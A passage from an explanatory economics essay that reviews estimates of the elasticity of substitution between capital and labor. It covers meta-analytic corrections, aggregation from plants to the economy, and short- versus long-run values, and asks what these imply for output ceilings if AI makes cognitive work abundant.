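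Changing the synthetic study's preference from the long run to the short run gives a σ of −0.11, which is impossible for a firm that minimizes its costs. The method adds and subtracts average effects as if each were the same size in every study, and this evidently fails at the low end. That is also a reason for caution about the central value of 0.30, which is not far from the low end.

A regression on so many features can also produce patterns by accident, because the 3,186 estimates come from only 121 studies, and estimates from one study share most of their features. *Ecological meta-analyses often produce unwarranted results* reanalyzes 14 meta-analyses in ecology. A meaningless label, assigned at random to groups of results, was statistically significant in 38% of cases, against the expected 5%. To guard against such accidental patterns, Gechert and colleagues reran their regression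 with standard errors that allow for the grouping of estimates by study. The effect of estimating σ from capital's share of income, which had looked almost certain, was no longer significant. The effects of industry data, the labor condition and normalization remained significant.

An earlier version of the survey, *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?* (Gechert, Havránek and colleagues, 2019), recommended setting σ to 0.3 in economic models. The later version calls 0.3 a best guess, conditional on the literature available before 2019, and adds that a meta-analysis can solve only methodological problems that at least one earlier study has solved. So if no study has fully separated σ from the bias of technical change, a meta-analysis can't do so by weighting the studies.

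### One average for many elasticities

The 121 studies estimate different things. Some measure how a steel industry responds to wages within a year, and others how whole countries differ after decades. Andrews and Kasy's method estimates both the mean of the underlying elasticities and how much they vary. Its mean of 0.43 and estimated spread imply that about one in eight elasticities is above one and about one in five is negative. Negative values can't be right, so part of the spread must be leftover error rather than real variation between industries or countries.

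Even a correct mean estimate of σ can mislead a forecaster, because the output ceiling rises faster and faster as σ approaches one. Suppose a forecaster considers σ equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 in an economy where each input earns half of income. At the mean of 0.5, output can at most double. But the ceiling is 1.35 times current output if σ is 0.3 and 5 times if σ is 0.7, for an average of about 3.2 times.

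A second survey finds a higher and wider range. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) analyzed 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. It puts the long-run σ for the whole economy at 0.45 to 0.87 and, like Gechert and colleagues, rejects a σ of one. Most of its estimates for single industries did not differ significantly from the one for the whole economy. The 2016 working-paper version, *The elasticity of factor substitution between capital and labor in the US*, used 738 estimates from 41 studies and arrived at a narrower range of 0.6 to 0.7.

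The two surveys agree that σ is below one but not on how far below. Selective reporting probably explains some of the gap, because Gechert and colleagues say they were the first to correct this literature for it. The surveys also seem to disagree about technical change. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation between estimates to how researchers model it, while Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about it have little systematic effect.

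The two surveys may disagree less than they seem to, because technology may well matter in both. If most progress is labor-augmenting, ignoring it distorts the labor condition much more than the capital condition. Some of that distortion would then appear in the difference Gechert and colleagues find between the two conditions, which is one of their largest effects. They also say that normalized functions give lower estimates because normalization helps researchers identify technical change.

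### A correction that changed direction

The elasticity between skilled and unskilled labor has a similar literature, and some economists use it as a stand-in for the elasticity between cognitive and physical work. This literature also helps show how far one can trust this kind of correction, because the same four economists corrected its estimates twice and got opposite answers.

The discussion paper *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) collected 729 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor from 76 studies, with a mean of 1.9. Correcting for publication bias lowered the mean to 1. Also allowing for errors in the data lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.9 for the United States, which would make skilled and unskilled workers gross complements. The published version, *Publication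 and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), puts the mean at 4, with a lower bound of 2, which makes them strong substitutes.

The reversal happens because most of these studies regress the relative wage of skilled workers on their relative number, and the size of the coefficient is 1/σ rather than σ. The published version tests for bias in 1/σ because that is the estimate researchers see when they decide whether to report a result.

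Suppose the true σ is 4, so its inverse is 0.25. Five equally good studies estimate the inverse at −0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55, each with a standard error of 0.15. Only the last two estimates are statistically significant. If only those two are published, the average published inverse is 0.475, which implies a σ of about 2.1. Selective reporting has made the estimate of σ too small, and correcting for it raises the estimate.

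The discussion paper used σ rather than its inverse, and converting each inverse into σ probably created a pattern that resembles selective publication. An inverse of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.15 becomes a σ of 1.8 with a standard error of about 0.5. An inverse of 0.10 with the same standard error becomes a σ of 10 with a standard error of about 15. Large values of σ then have large standard errors even if every study is published, so the funnel correction lowers the mean when it should not.

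Errors in the data on worker numbers work in the opposite direction, shrinking the estimated inverse toward zero (attenuation bias) and so making σ look too large. The published version finds both biases and concludes that publication bias is stronger. Converting estimates from inverses also causes problems in other research. *Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) collected 1,320 estimates of how strongly the supply of workers to a firm responds to its wage, and found that those converted from inverses were markedly larger than those estimated directly.

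The capital-labor result is unlikely to reverse in this way. In the capital and labor conditions, the coefficient is σ itself, so a preference for positive and significant results pushes σ up. When Gechert and colleagues kept only the 2,316 estimates that needed no conversion, the corrected mean was 0.46, close to the 0.49 for the full set.

Where the coefficient is σ, errors in measured prices make σ look too small. This attenuation bias partly offsets publication bias in the published average. Gechert and colleagues correct for publication bias, but their only adjustment for errors in the data is to account for which studies used instrumental variables. If those errors are large, even 0.5 is too low.

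### What the corrections do to the ceiling

The next table shows the ceiling formula's result for each of the main values, again assuming that each input starts with half of income and the physical input stays fixed.

| Value of σ | Where it comes from | Output ceiling | Output if cognitive input rises 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Average of published estimates | 512 | 17 |
| 0.87 | Top of Knoblach and colleagues' range | 103 | 13 |
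| 0.6 | Upper bound for Gechert and colleagues' preferred methods | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | Average corrected for selective reporting | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.45 | Bottom of Knoblach and colleagues' range | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues' preferred methods | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Correcting for selective reporting is the better supported of the two steps and also matters far more to a forecast. For a thousandfold rise in cognitive input, it lowers predicted output from 17 times today's level to twice today's level. The contested step, which lowers the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, reduces predicted output only from 2 to 1.35 times today's level. However, Knoblach and colleagues' range still allows anything from 1.8 to 13 times today's level.

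All these figures use σ between capital and labor as if it were σ between cognitive and physical inputs. But labor in the 121 studies includes both accountants and warehouse workers, and capital both software and buildings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly objects that such estimates combine too many kinds of capital to reveal much about AI.

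## From plants and industries to the whole economy

Even a perfect measurement of σ in a typical factory would not give σ for a country, because higher wages also shift spending between producers. Suppose one bakery shapes its loaves by hand and spends 20% of its capital and labor budget on ovens and premises and the rest on wages, while another in the same city runs a production line and spends 40% on capital. When wages rise, each bakery buys a few more machines. But handmade bread also becomes more expensive relative to factory bread, so some customers switch and the factory bakery grows. Capital per worker in the bread industry therefore rises by more than either bakery's own purchases would suggest. The same thing happens between industries when higher wages lead households to eat out less and buy more frozen dinners.

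### Adding up plants

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, worked out how to combine these two responses. Take an industry in which every plant has the same σ and faces the same elasticity of demand ε, the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when its price rises 1% relative to its competitors' prices. Then

σ_industry = (1 − χ)·σ_plant + χ·ε

The weight χ (chi), called the heterogeneity index, measures how much plants differ in capital intensity. It is the variance of capital's share of cost across plants, with larger plants counting for more, divided by the product of the industry's capital share and its labor share. If all plants are equally capital-intensive, χ is zero. No plant gains an advantage over the others when wages rise, so the industry has the same σ as its plants. If some plants use only capital and the rest use only labor, χ is one and all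 substitution happens through customers switching between plants.

Suppose the two bakeries are the same size, σ is 0.4 in each, and ε is 4. A 1% rise in wages raises costs by 0.8% at the hand bakery and 0.6% at the factory bakery. Handmade bread becomes 0.2% more expensive relative to factory bread, and its sales fall by 0.8% relative to those of factory bread. The industry's capital share is 30%, and each bakery is 10 percentage points away from that, so the variance is 0.01 and χ is 0.01 ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.048. This gives

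σ_industry = 0.952 × 0.4 + 0.048 × 4 ≈ 0.57

About two thirds of the substitution happens inside the bakeries, and one third comes from customers switching between them. If the bakeries differed more, with capital shares of 10% and 50%, χ would rise to 0.19 and the industry's σ to 1.09, even though neither bakery had become better at replacing workers with machines. In an economy where each input starts with half of income, the ceiling formula implies that output can reach at most 2.5 times today's level if σ is 0.57, but has no limit if σ is 1.09.

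The formula holds for small changes in wages. A large change would also alter the plants' capital shares and sizes, and therefore χ itself.

### Measuring the parts

Oberfield and Raval took σ within plants from Raval's earlier estimates, made by comparing places with different wages. Raval used the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. He compared plants in the same narrow industry across commuting zones, clusters of counties within which many people travel to work. His estimates ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across census years. Wage differences between zones are very persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so the plants have had time to adjust to them.

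High local wages could also reflect skilled workers or unusual technology. Raval adjusted wages for education, experience and demographics, and then used only the wage differences predicted by climate and terrain or by the growth of industries outside manufacturing. His estimates of the elasticity ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. Comparing plants within the same firm gave higher estimates, between 0.55 and 0.65. Oberfield and Raval suspect that these are too high, because firms tend to pay similar wages at all their sites, so their plants face smaller wage differences than the local figures suggest.

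The heterogeneity index comes from a yearly survey of about 50,000 plants. In 1987 it averaged 0.1 within industries and was below 0.2 in all of them.

Demand was harder to measure, because the census rarely records what a plant's customers would have bought at another price. Oberfield and Raval inferred ε from markups. In their model, a plant that maximizes profit charges ε/(ε−1) times its cost, so revenue 25% above cost implies an ε of 5. Their estimates for 1987 ranged from 3 to 7 across industries and averaged 5. But about half of a plant's costs are materials, such as flour, so a rise in wages raises its prices by less than in the bakery example, and customers shift less. The full formula therefore replaces ε with a mix of ε and the elasticity between materials and other inputs. This mix averaged 2.9 in 1987.

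In 1987, σ inside plants averaged 0.43 and χ averaged 0.1, so the formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.68, which matches Oberfield and Raval's average estimate for an industry. They then applied the formula again, with industries in place of plants. Capital shares differ even less between industries than between plants (the index is 0.07), and the elasticity of demand between industries is only about one, so this step raises the estimate slightly, to 0.72 for all of US manufacturing. Across years and specifications, they put the manufacturing elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7.

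### How far to trust the sum

The demand estimates look like the weakest part because they come from plants' markups, which depend on more than customers. Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Web Appendix for Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated demand directly for six simple products, including bread, coffee and plywood, for which the census records physical quantities as well as sales. They got an average industry σ of 0.44, compared with 0.50 from markups for the same products.

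They also made estimates without the formula, by adding up the plants in each commuting zone and regressing the totals on local wages. For narrowly defined industries, the estimates were 0.45 to 0.7, close to the formula's results. For manufacturing as a whole, they were 1.1 to 1.6 when every zone counted equally and −0.45 to 0.01 when larger zones counted for more. The likely reason is that zones specialize. A zone full of oil refineries has more capital per worker than a zone full of clothing factories, whatever its wages. In regressions on broad units, such differences in what places produce can look like substitution. This may partly explain why Gechert and colleagues found that estimates depend heavily on whether a study compares countries or industries.

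Plant openings and closures widen the range. In a high-wage town, some labor-intensive plants have closed, so a comparison between towns already includes part of the response that the formula adds later. Estimating ε from markups also overstates it if revenue must cover overhead costs. For these reasons, Oberfield and Raval treat their main estimate, which averages 0.65, as an upper bound. Their lower bound of 0.35 comes from following individual plants over time and assuming that customers respond only weakly. These bounds put the output ceiling between 1.45 and 3.6 times today's level.

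The review *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* objects that the method depends more on the structure of a model than other approaches do, but adds that this matters little for US manufacturing, where capital shares vary so little between plants that different models mostly give 0.5 to 0.7. Oberfield co-wrote the review, so it isn't independent, but the argument is sound. It also implies that the range is narrow because American plants have similar capital shares, not because of the method itself. The earlier version of Oberfield and Raval's paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014), found a substantially higher σ in less-developed countries, presumably because modern factories there compete with workshops that own hardly any machinery.

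### Fixed proportions in every plant

In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy can substitute capital for labor even when none of its production units can. His model has many small units. Each needs a fixed amount of labor and a fixed amount of capital per unit of output, has limited capacity, and operates only if the price of its product covers the cost of both inputs. σ is therefore zero in every unit. But when wages rise, the units that need the most labor shut down, and capital per worker rises in the economy as a whole.

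How much σ rises from single units to the whole economy depends on how many units are close to shutting down. Houthakker assumed that the productivity of labor and the productivity of capital vary between units according to two independent Pareto distributions. A Pareto distribution, often used to describe high incomes, has many ordinary values and a long tail of extreme ones, and the tail has the same shape at every scale. If wages double, many units close, but those still operating have the same spread of labor costs per dollar of sales as the larger group had before. Labor's share of income therefore stays the same whatever happens to wages, which means σ for the economy is exactly one. The economy as a whole is Cobb-Douglas, even though no individual unit substitutes capital for labor.

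Houthakker's result depends on strong conditions. Buyers must not care which unit made a product, and the Pareto tails must never run out, so that whenever one input becomes cheaper, there are idle units that use a lot of it and very little of the other. A 1968 paper by David Levhari showed that other distributions give other elasticities. If cognitive work became nearly free, Houthakker's result would require an endless stock of unused production methods that need a great deal of thinking and almost no machines, energy or materials, and the Pareto distribution assumes that these methods exist.

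American factories are very different from Houthakker's economy. In a typical narrow industry in 1987, a plant at the 90th percentile spent nearly six times as much on capital per dollar of wages as a plant at the 10th percentile. Oberfield and Raval calculated that this gap corresponds to a χ of about 0.08. With the 1987 averages for plant-level σ and demand elasticity, an industry would need a χ of about 0.23 to reach an industry-level σ of one, and the gap between those two plants would have to be more than twentyfold.

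### Farms, factories and services

Oberfield and Raval studied manufacturing because it is the only US sector with data on both capital and labor for individual plants. But manufacturing produces only about a tenth of US output. It excludes hospitals, schools, shops, banks, law firms, software companies, construction sites and farms, where people do most of the country's office work and much of its manual work.

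For the rest of the economy, there are only sector totals. *Sectoral Technology and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi, 2015) uses US data from 1947 to 2010 to estimate σ for three broad sectors and the whole economy. Its manufacturing sector includes construction and mining, and its services sector includes everything else except farming, fishing and forestry. The next table compares its estimates with Oberfield and Raval's. The last two columns use the same assumptions as the earlier tables.

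| Level | σ | Output ceiling | Output if cognitive input rises 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average manufacturing plant, 1987 (Oberfield and Raval) | 0.43 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Average manufacturing industry, 1987 (Oberfield and Raval) | 0.68 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| All manufacturing, 1987 (Oberfield and Raval) | 0.72 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Services (Herrendorf and colleagues) | 0.75 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Manufacturing, construction and mining (Herrendorf and colleagues) | 0.80 | 16 | 8.3 |
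| Whole economy (Herrendorf and colleagues) | 0.84 | 38 | 11 |
| Farming (Herrendorf and colleagues) | 1.58 | none | 186 |

The farming row can't be a forecast, because it would mean that the same land and machines, with enough thinking, could yield 186 times the harvest. Herrendorf and colleagues attribute the high σ to the mechanization that followed the Second World War, when machines replaced farm workers on a large scale. That explanation seems right historically, but their method can only distinguish a high σ from technical progress that favored machines by assuming that such progress ran at a constant rate for six decades.

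The services sector includes owner-occupied homes, which the national accounts treat as capital that produces housing. Homes account for much of the sector's capital, but hardly anyone works in them for pay, so it is unclear how well the estimate of σ for services applies to an office or a hospital.

The estimate for the whole economy, 0.84, is higher than the estimates for services and manufacturing, and farming is too small to account for much of the difference. Shifts of spending between the two large sectors can't account for it either. Oberfield and Raval applied their formula to services and manufacturing and found that capital's share of income was 36% in one and 35% in the other, which makes χ about 0.0001. The economy's σ is then an average of the two sectors' values. That average is 0.76 with Herrendorf and colleagues' sector estimates, and 0.62 with a competing set by Alvarez-Cuadrado,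 Long and Poschke, who put services at 0.53 to 0.57. The output ceiling is 9 times today's level with the first set and 3.1 times with the second, mainly because the two sets differ on services, for which nobody has plant-level data.

### Bottlenecks inside firms and between goods

A forecaster who uses one of these estimates also assumes its level of aggregation and its mix of industries. This matters for arguments based on engineering. Even if no amount of extra design work can replace a test bench in a particular factory, it doesn't follow that σ is low for the whole economy.

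Plants differ a lot in how easily they substitute capital for labor. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Supplement to “Micro Data and Macro Technology”*, estimated σ separately for plants with low, middling and high capital intensity for their industry. It was close to zero for plants with the least capital per dollar of wages and highest for those near the middle. Plants that can hardly substitute at all still contribute to substitution in their industry, because when wages rise they lose customers to plants that rely less on labor.

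Labor's share of income in US manufacturing fell by 20 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, while its share at the median manufacturing firm rose from 71% to 74%. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, explain this with a model in which automating a task has a fixed cost that only large firms find worth paying. As capital gets cheaper, capital and labor become substitutes in those large firms but remain complements in the median firm. Oberfield and Raval instead attribute the decline in labor's share mainly to biased technical change and keep σ below one. Under either explanation, a forecast based on the median firm would have predicted the wrong direction for the sector.

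For the phone company in Jones's example, drop tests and tooling might hold back output however cheap design becomes. Buyers could still shift their spending to things that need little tooling, such as games, tutoring or software, and the economy would then gain more from cheap cognitive work than the company does. The size of that extra gain depends on how far people accept the alternatives, and someone who needs a hip replacement won't accept tutoring instead.

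Substitution can also be easy inside every firm while a bottleneck exists between goods. Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size, with capital shares of 10% and 90%, and σ is 1.5 inside each. Suppose also that households want the two products in fixed proportions, so the elasticity of demand between them is zero. Then χ is 0.64, and the formula gives an elasticity of 0.36 × 1.5, or 0.54, for the whole economy. Capital and labor would be gross complements in the economy as a whole even though they are gross substitutes in every firm.

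Substitution between sectors matters little for capital and labor, because large sectors have such similar capital shares. It may matter more for cognitive and physical inputs. A law firm or a software company spends nearly all its budget on cognitive work, while a roofing company or a meatpacking plant spends little on it. Differences that large would put χ far above the 0.07 that Oberfield and Raval found between manufacturing industries, and the economy's σ would depend heavily on how readily people switch between cognitive goods, such as legal advice, and physical goods, such as roofs. Studies of services and manufacturing put the elasticity between those two sectors at zero to 0.5. If the elasticity between cognitive and physical goods is similar, it would pull the economy's σ down even if AI could easily replace physical inputs inside each firm.

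## Short run, long run and change over the decades

When wages rise, customers can switch bakeries within a week, but a bakery may keep its oven for twenty years. An estimate of σ therefore depends on how long firms have had to respond. It may also depend on the era, because replacing workers with machines could have been easier in 2005 than in 1965. People describe both as σ changing over time, but a forecaster can handle the first by choosing a value that suits the forecast's horizon, while the second requires guessing how σ will change in future decades.

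### Why firms take years to respond

Economists call equipment putty-clay when its design is flexible before it is built and rigid afterwards. Leif Johansen introduced the idea in 1959. A firm ordering a machine can choose a design that needs many operators or few, but once the machine is installed, that number is fixed. *Putty-Clay Automation* (Martinez, 2021) applies the idea to robots, which can do only the tasks they were designed for, even after better designs appear.

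A hypothetical soft-drink company has twenty bottling lines, each of which lasts twenty years, and replaces one a year. Wages rise 10% relative to the price of machines and stay there. The best new design now uses 10% more capital per worker, so σ is one for new lines and zero for old ones. After a year, one line in twenty is new, capital per worker has risen by 0.5%, and an economist comparing the company before and after the wage rise would estimate σ at 0.05. The estimate would be 0.25 after five years, 0.5 after ten and 1 after twenty.

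Real firms can respond somewhat faster, for example by scrapping the lines that need the most labor before they wear out. Paul Samuelson made the general point in 1947 that the response to a permanent change, once everything can adjust, may be larger than the response to a temporary one. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield use this argument to criticize regressions with a time trend. The trend may absorb the slow movements in wages and capital, so the estimate of σ reflects only quick reactions. Raval's estimate of 0.56 for US manufacturing, from such a regression, could be too low for this reason.

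### Estimates built for the long run

Chirinko and Mallick (2014), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, tried to measure the long-run response directly, using data on 35 US industries from 1960 to 2005. They replaced each year's figures with a seven-year weighted average centered on that year, which gets the most weight (23%). This smooths away recessions and other short swings and mostly leaves movements lasting eight years or more. They then regressed the growth of capital per unit of output on the growth of capital's rental price.

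The long-run estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, was 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimate was 0.23 with unsmoothed data and 0.19 with only short-run fluctuations. The horizon therefore matters a lot, but even the long-run estimate is far below one.

Most of their checks moved the estimate of 0.41 only a little. It was 0.33 when they used capital per worker instead of capital per unit of output, 0.45 when they used only the price changes that federal tax rates could predict, and 0.54 when they measured output as value added. If the true σ were one, errors would have to make up about 60% of the variation in the price data to produce an estimate of 0.41.

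Chirinko and Mallick's estimate of σ still depends partly on assumptions about technology. As a check, they calculated each industry's technical progress and added it to the regression, but to do that they first had to assume a value of σ. Assuming 0.5 gave an estimate of 0.33, and assuming 1.5 gave 0.73, which is still below one.

They also report that the estimate hardly changes when the cutoff rises from eight years to infinity. But their average never covers more than seven years, and an infinite cutoff gives those seven years equal weight. The yearly change in such an average is one seventh of the change over seven years, so even with an infinite cutoff the regression compares changes over roughly seven years. An eleven-year window gave an estimate of 0.38. These results are decent evidence that σ does not climb toward one within about a decade, but little evidence about what happens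 over three or four decades.

Raval's plant comparisons, which also reflect long-run adjustment, gave similar values of about 0.3 to 0.5.

### The argument from constant shares

The main reason to expect a long-run σ near one is that capital's and labor's shares of income have changed little. In the US data compiled in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (Jones 2003), capital received 30.9% of income in 1960 and 33.6% in 1996, although workers had far more equipment by then.

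A σ of one would explain this, but so would a σ below one combined with purely labor-augmenting progress. Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that steady growth requires one or the other. The dispute is therefore over whether progress has been purely labor-augmenting. Jones argues that it has not, because equipment has kept getting cheaper. Cheaper machines affect income shares much as more productive machines do, so if σ is below one, they should have reduced capital's share.

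León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, estimate that US investment goods became about 0.7% a year cheaper relative to consumption goods between 1948 and 2013, or 37% in total. If rental prices fell equally fast and the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 0.4, capital's share should have dropped from 33% to about 25%, but no comparable decline occurred.

But the result depends on the price series. Eden and Gaggl's series for the whole capital stock, which includes buildings, is nearly flat, so it leaves little missing decline to explain, at least since the 1970s. Another possibility, which Daron Acemoglu has modeled, is that inventors look for ways to save labor because labor keeps getting more expensive. Jones objects that progress in this model becomes purely labor-augmenting only if the costs of the two kinds of research are balanced exactly right.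 The objection is fair, but a σ of exactly one would also be a remarkable coincidence unless something causes it.

### How new methods could bring σ to one

Jones proposed a cause, using a model in which each production method is a recipe that specifies how much capital a worker needs and how much the worker then produces. With any one recipe, extra capital is useless, so σ is zero. Researchers discover new recipes at random. As an economy accumulates capital, its firms can use recipes that previously required too much capital, and they choose the best of them.

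The result depends on how the quality of recipes is distributed. Jones assumes Pareto distributions, as Houthakker did for production units. Each 1% increase in capital per worker then raises the output of the best usable recipe by a constant percentage. In a simulation with 300 recipes, the increase was 0.336%, close to the one third of a percent that the theory predicts. A constant percentage implies a constant capital share, and so a σ of one.

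In the published version, *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, Jones (2005) adds that the same assumption makes progress labor-augmenting in the long run. Jones also notes that growth models based on searching for ideas already need Pareto distributions for steady growth, which makes the assumption less arbitrary. But *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change* shows that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the labor-augmenting result.

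The plant evidence also seems hard to reconcile with a σ of one. If recipes for every input mix already exist, factories in a town where wages have been 10% higher for decades should have chosen recipes with about 10% more capital per worker. Raval found 3 to 5% more. A defender of the model could reply that companies design one process for all their factories, so local wages hardly affect the choice of recipe. That may be right, but then time and an incentive are not enough to make a factory adopt the right recipe.

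Jones's own data suggest that the long run is very long. Between 1960 and 1996, capital's share of income showed a clear trend, up or down, of at least 0.1 percentage points a year in 22 of 35 US industries. The share rose from about 25% to 42% in farming and fell from 41% to 22% in car manufacturing. These trends don't fit a σ of one over 36 years, unless something else, such as market power, was moving the shares. In Jones's hundred-year simulation, capital's share also swings widely, even though output per worker grows steadily at about 1.9% a year. The share falls gradually while the economy uses one recipe and jumps when the economy switches to another.

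### A low short-run value and a high long-run one

León-Ledesma and Satchi reconcile the low estimates with the constant shares by assuming that it is costly for firms to change technology. Firms choose from a range of technologies, some of which make better use of labor and others of capital. A company might move its customer service from telephones to a website, for example. σ is low while the firm keeps its old technology and rises as it switches. They prove that the long-run value is always above the short-run value, by an amount that depends on the range of technologies available. They choose a range that makes the long-run value exactly one, so the model shows only that a long-run σ of one is compatible with low estimates.

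In their most useful result for a forecaster, they simulated data from an economy with a short-run σ of 0.2 and a long-run σ of one, then ran the usual regression for labor on it. The estimate was 0.6, which is within the range of 0.4 to 0.7 that they cite for US time-series studies. A published estimate of 0.6 could therefore come from an economy whose long-run σ is one.

It could also describe an economy where σ stays at 0.6, and a regression on such data can't distinguish the two. Movements in labor's share give some support to León-Ledesma and Satchi. In US data from 1948 to 2013, labor's share tends to fall when output rises above trend, which is what a low short-run σ would produce. In slower movements, labor's share varies less relative to output, and the negative relationship disappears. But if σ rose toward one within several years, Chirinko and Mallick's smoothing should have produced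 a value well above 0.4. Their estimates roughly double between short swings and seven-year changes and then seem to level off. Probably σ rises with the horizon, but if it reaches one at all, it takes several decades.

### Has σ itself changed?

The value of σ at a given horizon may also have changed over the decades. Chirinko and Mallick estimated σ at 0.34 for 1960 to 1982 and 0.46 for 1983 to 2005. The difference is statistically significant, though they don't consider it economically important.

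At this pace σ would reach one around 2094, but two points are a poor basis for a trend. The estimate may also have risen for reasons other than a change in σ itself. The pooled regression gives more weight to industries whose prices moved more, so the estimate could rise because different industries dominated the later period. A change in the speed of labor-saving progress could have the same effect, since the identification problem applies to each half of the data separately.

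The economy's σ can also change because its mix of industries changes. Chirinko and Mallick estimated a σ for each industry and averaged them. The average is 0.66 when industries are weighted by their capital and 0.42 when they are weighted equally, so a few capital-heavy industries must be pulling the first figure up. One of them is probably finance, insurance and real estate, the only industry whose σ was not clearly different from one. With each industry's σ held fixed, the changing weights lowered the average for about twenty years and then raised it by nearly 0.04 from 1980 onward.

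The average was 0.86 for six industries that they expect to grow in a post-industrial economy, including trade, communications and services. They take this as a sign that σ will rise. But real estate is one of the six, and buildings may account for much of the result, as with the services estimates in the previous section.

The next table applies the same formula as before to these estimates, assuming that each input starts with half of income and that the physical input stays fixed.

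| What the estimate describes | σ | Output ceiling | Output if cognitive input rises 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short swings only | 0.19 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Slower movements, 1960–2005 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Slower movements, 1960–1982 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Slower movements, 1983–2005 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Separate σ for each industry, weighted by capital | 0.66 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Six post-industrial industries | 0.86 | 64 | 12 |
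| Jones's long run | 1 | none | 32 |

The measured change in σ between the two periods barely affects the forecast, because σ is below 0.5 in both. The choice between the pooled estimate and the separate industry estimates matters more, and the possibility that σ is near one in the long run matters most.

### Which horizon matters for AI

In the data behind these estimates, capital per worker grew by a few percent a year, so firms could nearly keep up by choosing slightly different machines when old ones wore out. AI could multiply cognitive input a hundredfold or more within a few years, while most factories, vehicles and power stations would still be designed for a time when cognitive labor was expensive. This favors using short-run estimates for forecasts that cover only a few years.

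But the short-run value of σ applies to fewer plants as firms replace old ones. Suppose cognitive input rises a thousandfold, σ is 0.19 in old plants and 0.66 in new ones, and firms replace a twentieth of their plants each year. After five years, a quarter of the plants are new and output is about 1.8 times its original level. After twenty years, it is 3.6 times. If σ is one in new plants, output is about 9 times its original level after five years. So the long-run value of σ can dominate a forecast well before firms have replaced most of their plants.

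AI might also shorten the long run by designing better plants that make the old ones obsolete sooner. If firms replaced a tenth of their plants each year instead of a twentieth, half the plants would be new after five years, and output would be 2.4 times its original level instead of 1.8. Some changes need no new equipment. For example, a delivery company can send the same trucks on better routes the next morning.

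*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, goes furthest in this direction by applying Jones's argument to AI research. If millions of AI researchers arrived at once, they would at first speed up progress only a little, because laboratories would still be organized around scarce researchers. Laboratories would then adapt their ways of working to the new mix of inputs. People might need years or decades to do this, but fast-thinking AIs might need only days or weeks, in which case the low short-run σ would have little effect.

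This is more plausible for AI research than for most of the economy, because computer chips stay flexible after they are built. A laboratory can run different experiments on the same chips from one day to the next, whereas a bottling line can only fill bottles.

Even where equipment is flexible, someone still has to find the new methods. In Jones's model, research discovers recipes without using up any capital. If AI can tell good recipes from bad ones by thinking alone, a large supply of it could do decades of searching very quickly. But if a phone company has to cast and drop a few hundred frames to learn whether a new alloy works, the physical bottleneck also limits the search for a way around it.

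## Automation changes the elasticity between capital and labor

New methods often give machines jobs that people used to do. A warehouse can raise its capital per worker by buying more forklifts per driver, or by installing a conveyor belt to replace people who carry boxes. The CES function treats the two cases alike, but the conveyor belt changes which work capital does, and AI seems likely to do the same on a much larger scale.

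### Tasks that machines or people can do

The task model describes production as a list of tasks, such as unloading a truck, shelving a box and packing an order. Either capital or labor can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Capital and labor are therefore perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks themselves are hard to substitute for each other, because extra unloading doesn't make up for missing packing. The task elasticity measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Aghion, Jones and Jones used a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* to treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began at least 200 years ago. Jones and Tonetti extended it so that machines and people can improve at different rates at each task.

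A firm gives a task to a machine when

(machine's output per hour ÷ rental price) ≥ (worker's output per hour ÷ wage)

If wages rise relative to rental prices, more tasks pass this test, and firms automate them.

Suppose a warehouse must complete 100 tasks for every batch of orders, in fixed proportions, so the task elasticity is zero. Machines do 40 of the tasks and people do 60, and each task takes about an hour of machine or human time. Wages then rise 10% relative to rental prices. If the division of tasks stayed the same, capital per worker wouldn't change, and an economist would estimate a σ of zero. But if the higher wage makes it worth giving one more task to a machine, the ratio of machine hours to working hours goes from 40:60 to 41:59, a rise of about 4%. The economist would then estimate a σ of about 0.4, even though the task elasticity is still zero and extra unloading can't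 make up for missing packing.

If all tasks cost about the same, the general relationship is

σ between capital and labor = task elasticity + m ÷ (β·(1−β))

where β is the share of tasks that machines do, and m is the share of all tasks, in percentage points, that switches to machines when relative wages rise by 1%. In the warehouse, β is 0.4 and m is 0.1, which gives 0 + 0.1 ÷ 0.24, or 0.42. With the same switching and a task elasticity of 0.3, σ would be 0.72, which happens to be Oberfield and Raval's figure for US manufacturing in 1987.

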